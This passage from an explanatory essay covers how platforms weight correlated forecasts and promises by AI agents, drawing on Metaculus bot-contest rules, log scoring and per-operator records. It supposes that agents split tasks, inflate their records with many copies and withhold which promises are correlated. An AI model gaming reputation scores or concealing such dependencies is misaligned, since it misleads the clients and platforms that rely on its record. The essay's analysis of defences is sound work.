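Three related questions count as 1.5 and 64 count as about 6. When the site repeats a question, it gets a weight of one half the second time, one third the third time, and so on. Applying this second rule to promises would sharply limit the credit for repeating an easy task, since a thousand promises of A would count as only about 7.5.

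The weights changed the contest's rankings considerably. One bot rose from 13th to 6th because its three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted as 1.5 forecasts. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these changes as a sign of how noisy the rankings were.

The formula is a compromise that counts 20 related promises as 4.2, which is right if their correlation is about 0.2 but too many if it is 0.5. Metaculus acknowledges that the degree of correlation is often a matter of judgment. An agent also knows better than the platform which of its promises depend on the same supplier or code, and it has a reason not to disclose this.

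Grouping doesn't undo splitting either. If the platform recognizes the ten steps of C as a group, they still have an average fulfilment rate of 93 percent and count as 3.1 promises. To undo it, the platform would have to score the group as one task.

If an agent will give a joint forecast for its promises, the scorer can account for correlation without choosing a weight. Under the log score, 20 separate forecasts of 0.9 have an expected penalty of 6.5. If the promises will either all be kept or all be broken, an honest joint forecast has an expected penalty of only 0.33, the same as for a single promise. An agent judged by its total penalty would have a reason to reveal the connection. But 20 promises can have more than a million combinations of outcomes, so agents would need a simpler way to describe how their promises are related.

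### One record per operator

If a platform publishes all of an operator's results as one record, the operator with 20 copies and 50 tasks each will show about 700 successes in 1,000 tasks. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points if the results are independent.

Forecasting contests use a stricter version. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allowed each user only one prize-eligible bot. The site's general competition rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once, including through several email addresses, identities or devices, and void all of that person's entries. Contest organizers can check identities before they pay prizes, but the operators of a market where anyone can easily open an account may never learn that 20 agents have the same owner.

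A combined record also misleads clients if it averages an operator's excellent translation agent with its poor accounting agent. The platform could show separate results for each agent and type of work beneath the operator's total, as long as it keeps listing retired agents.
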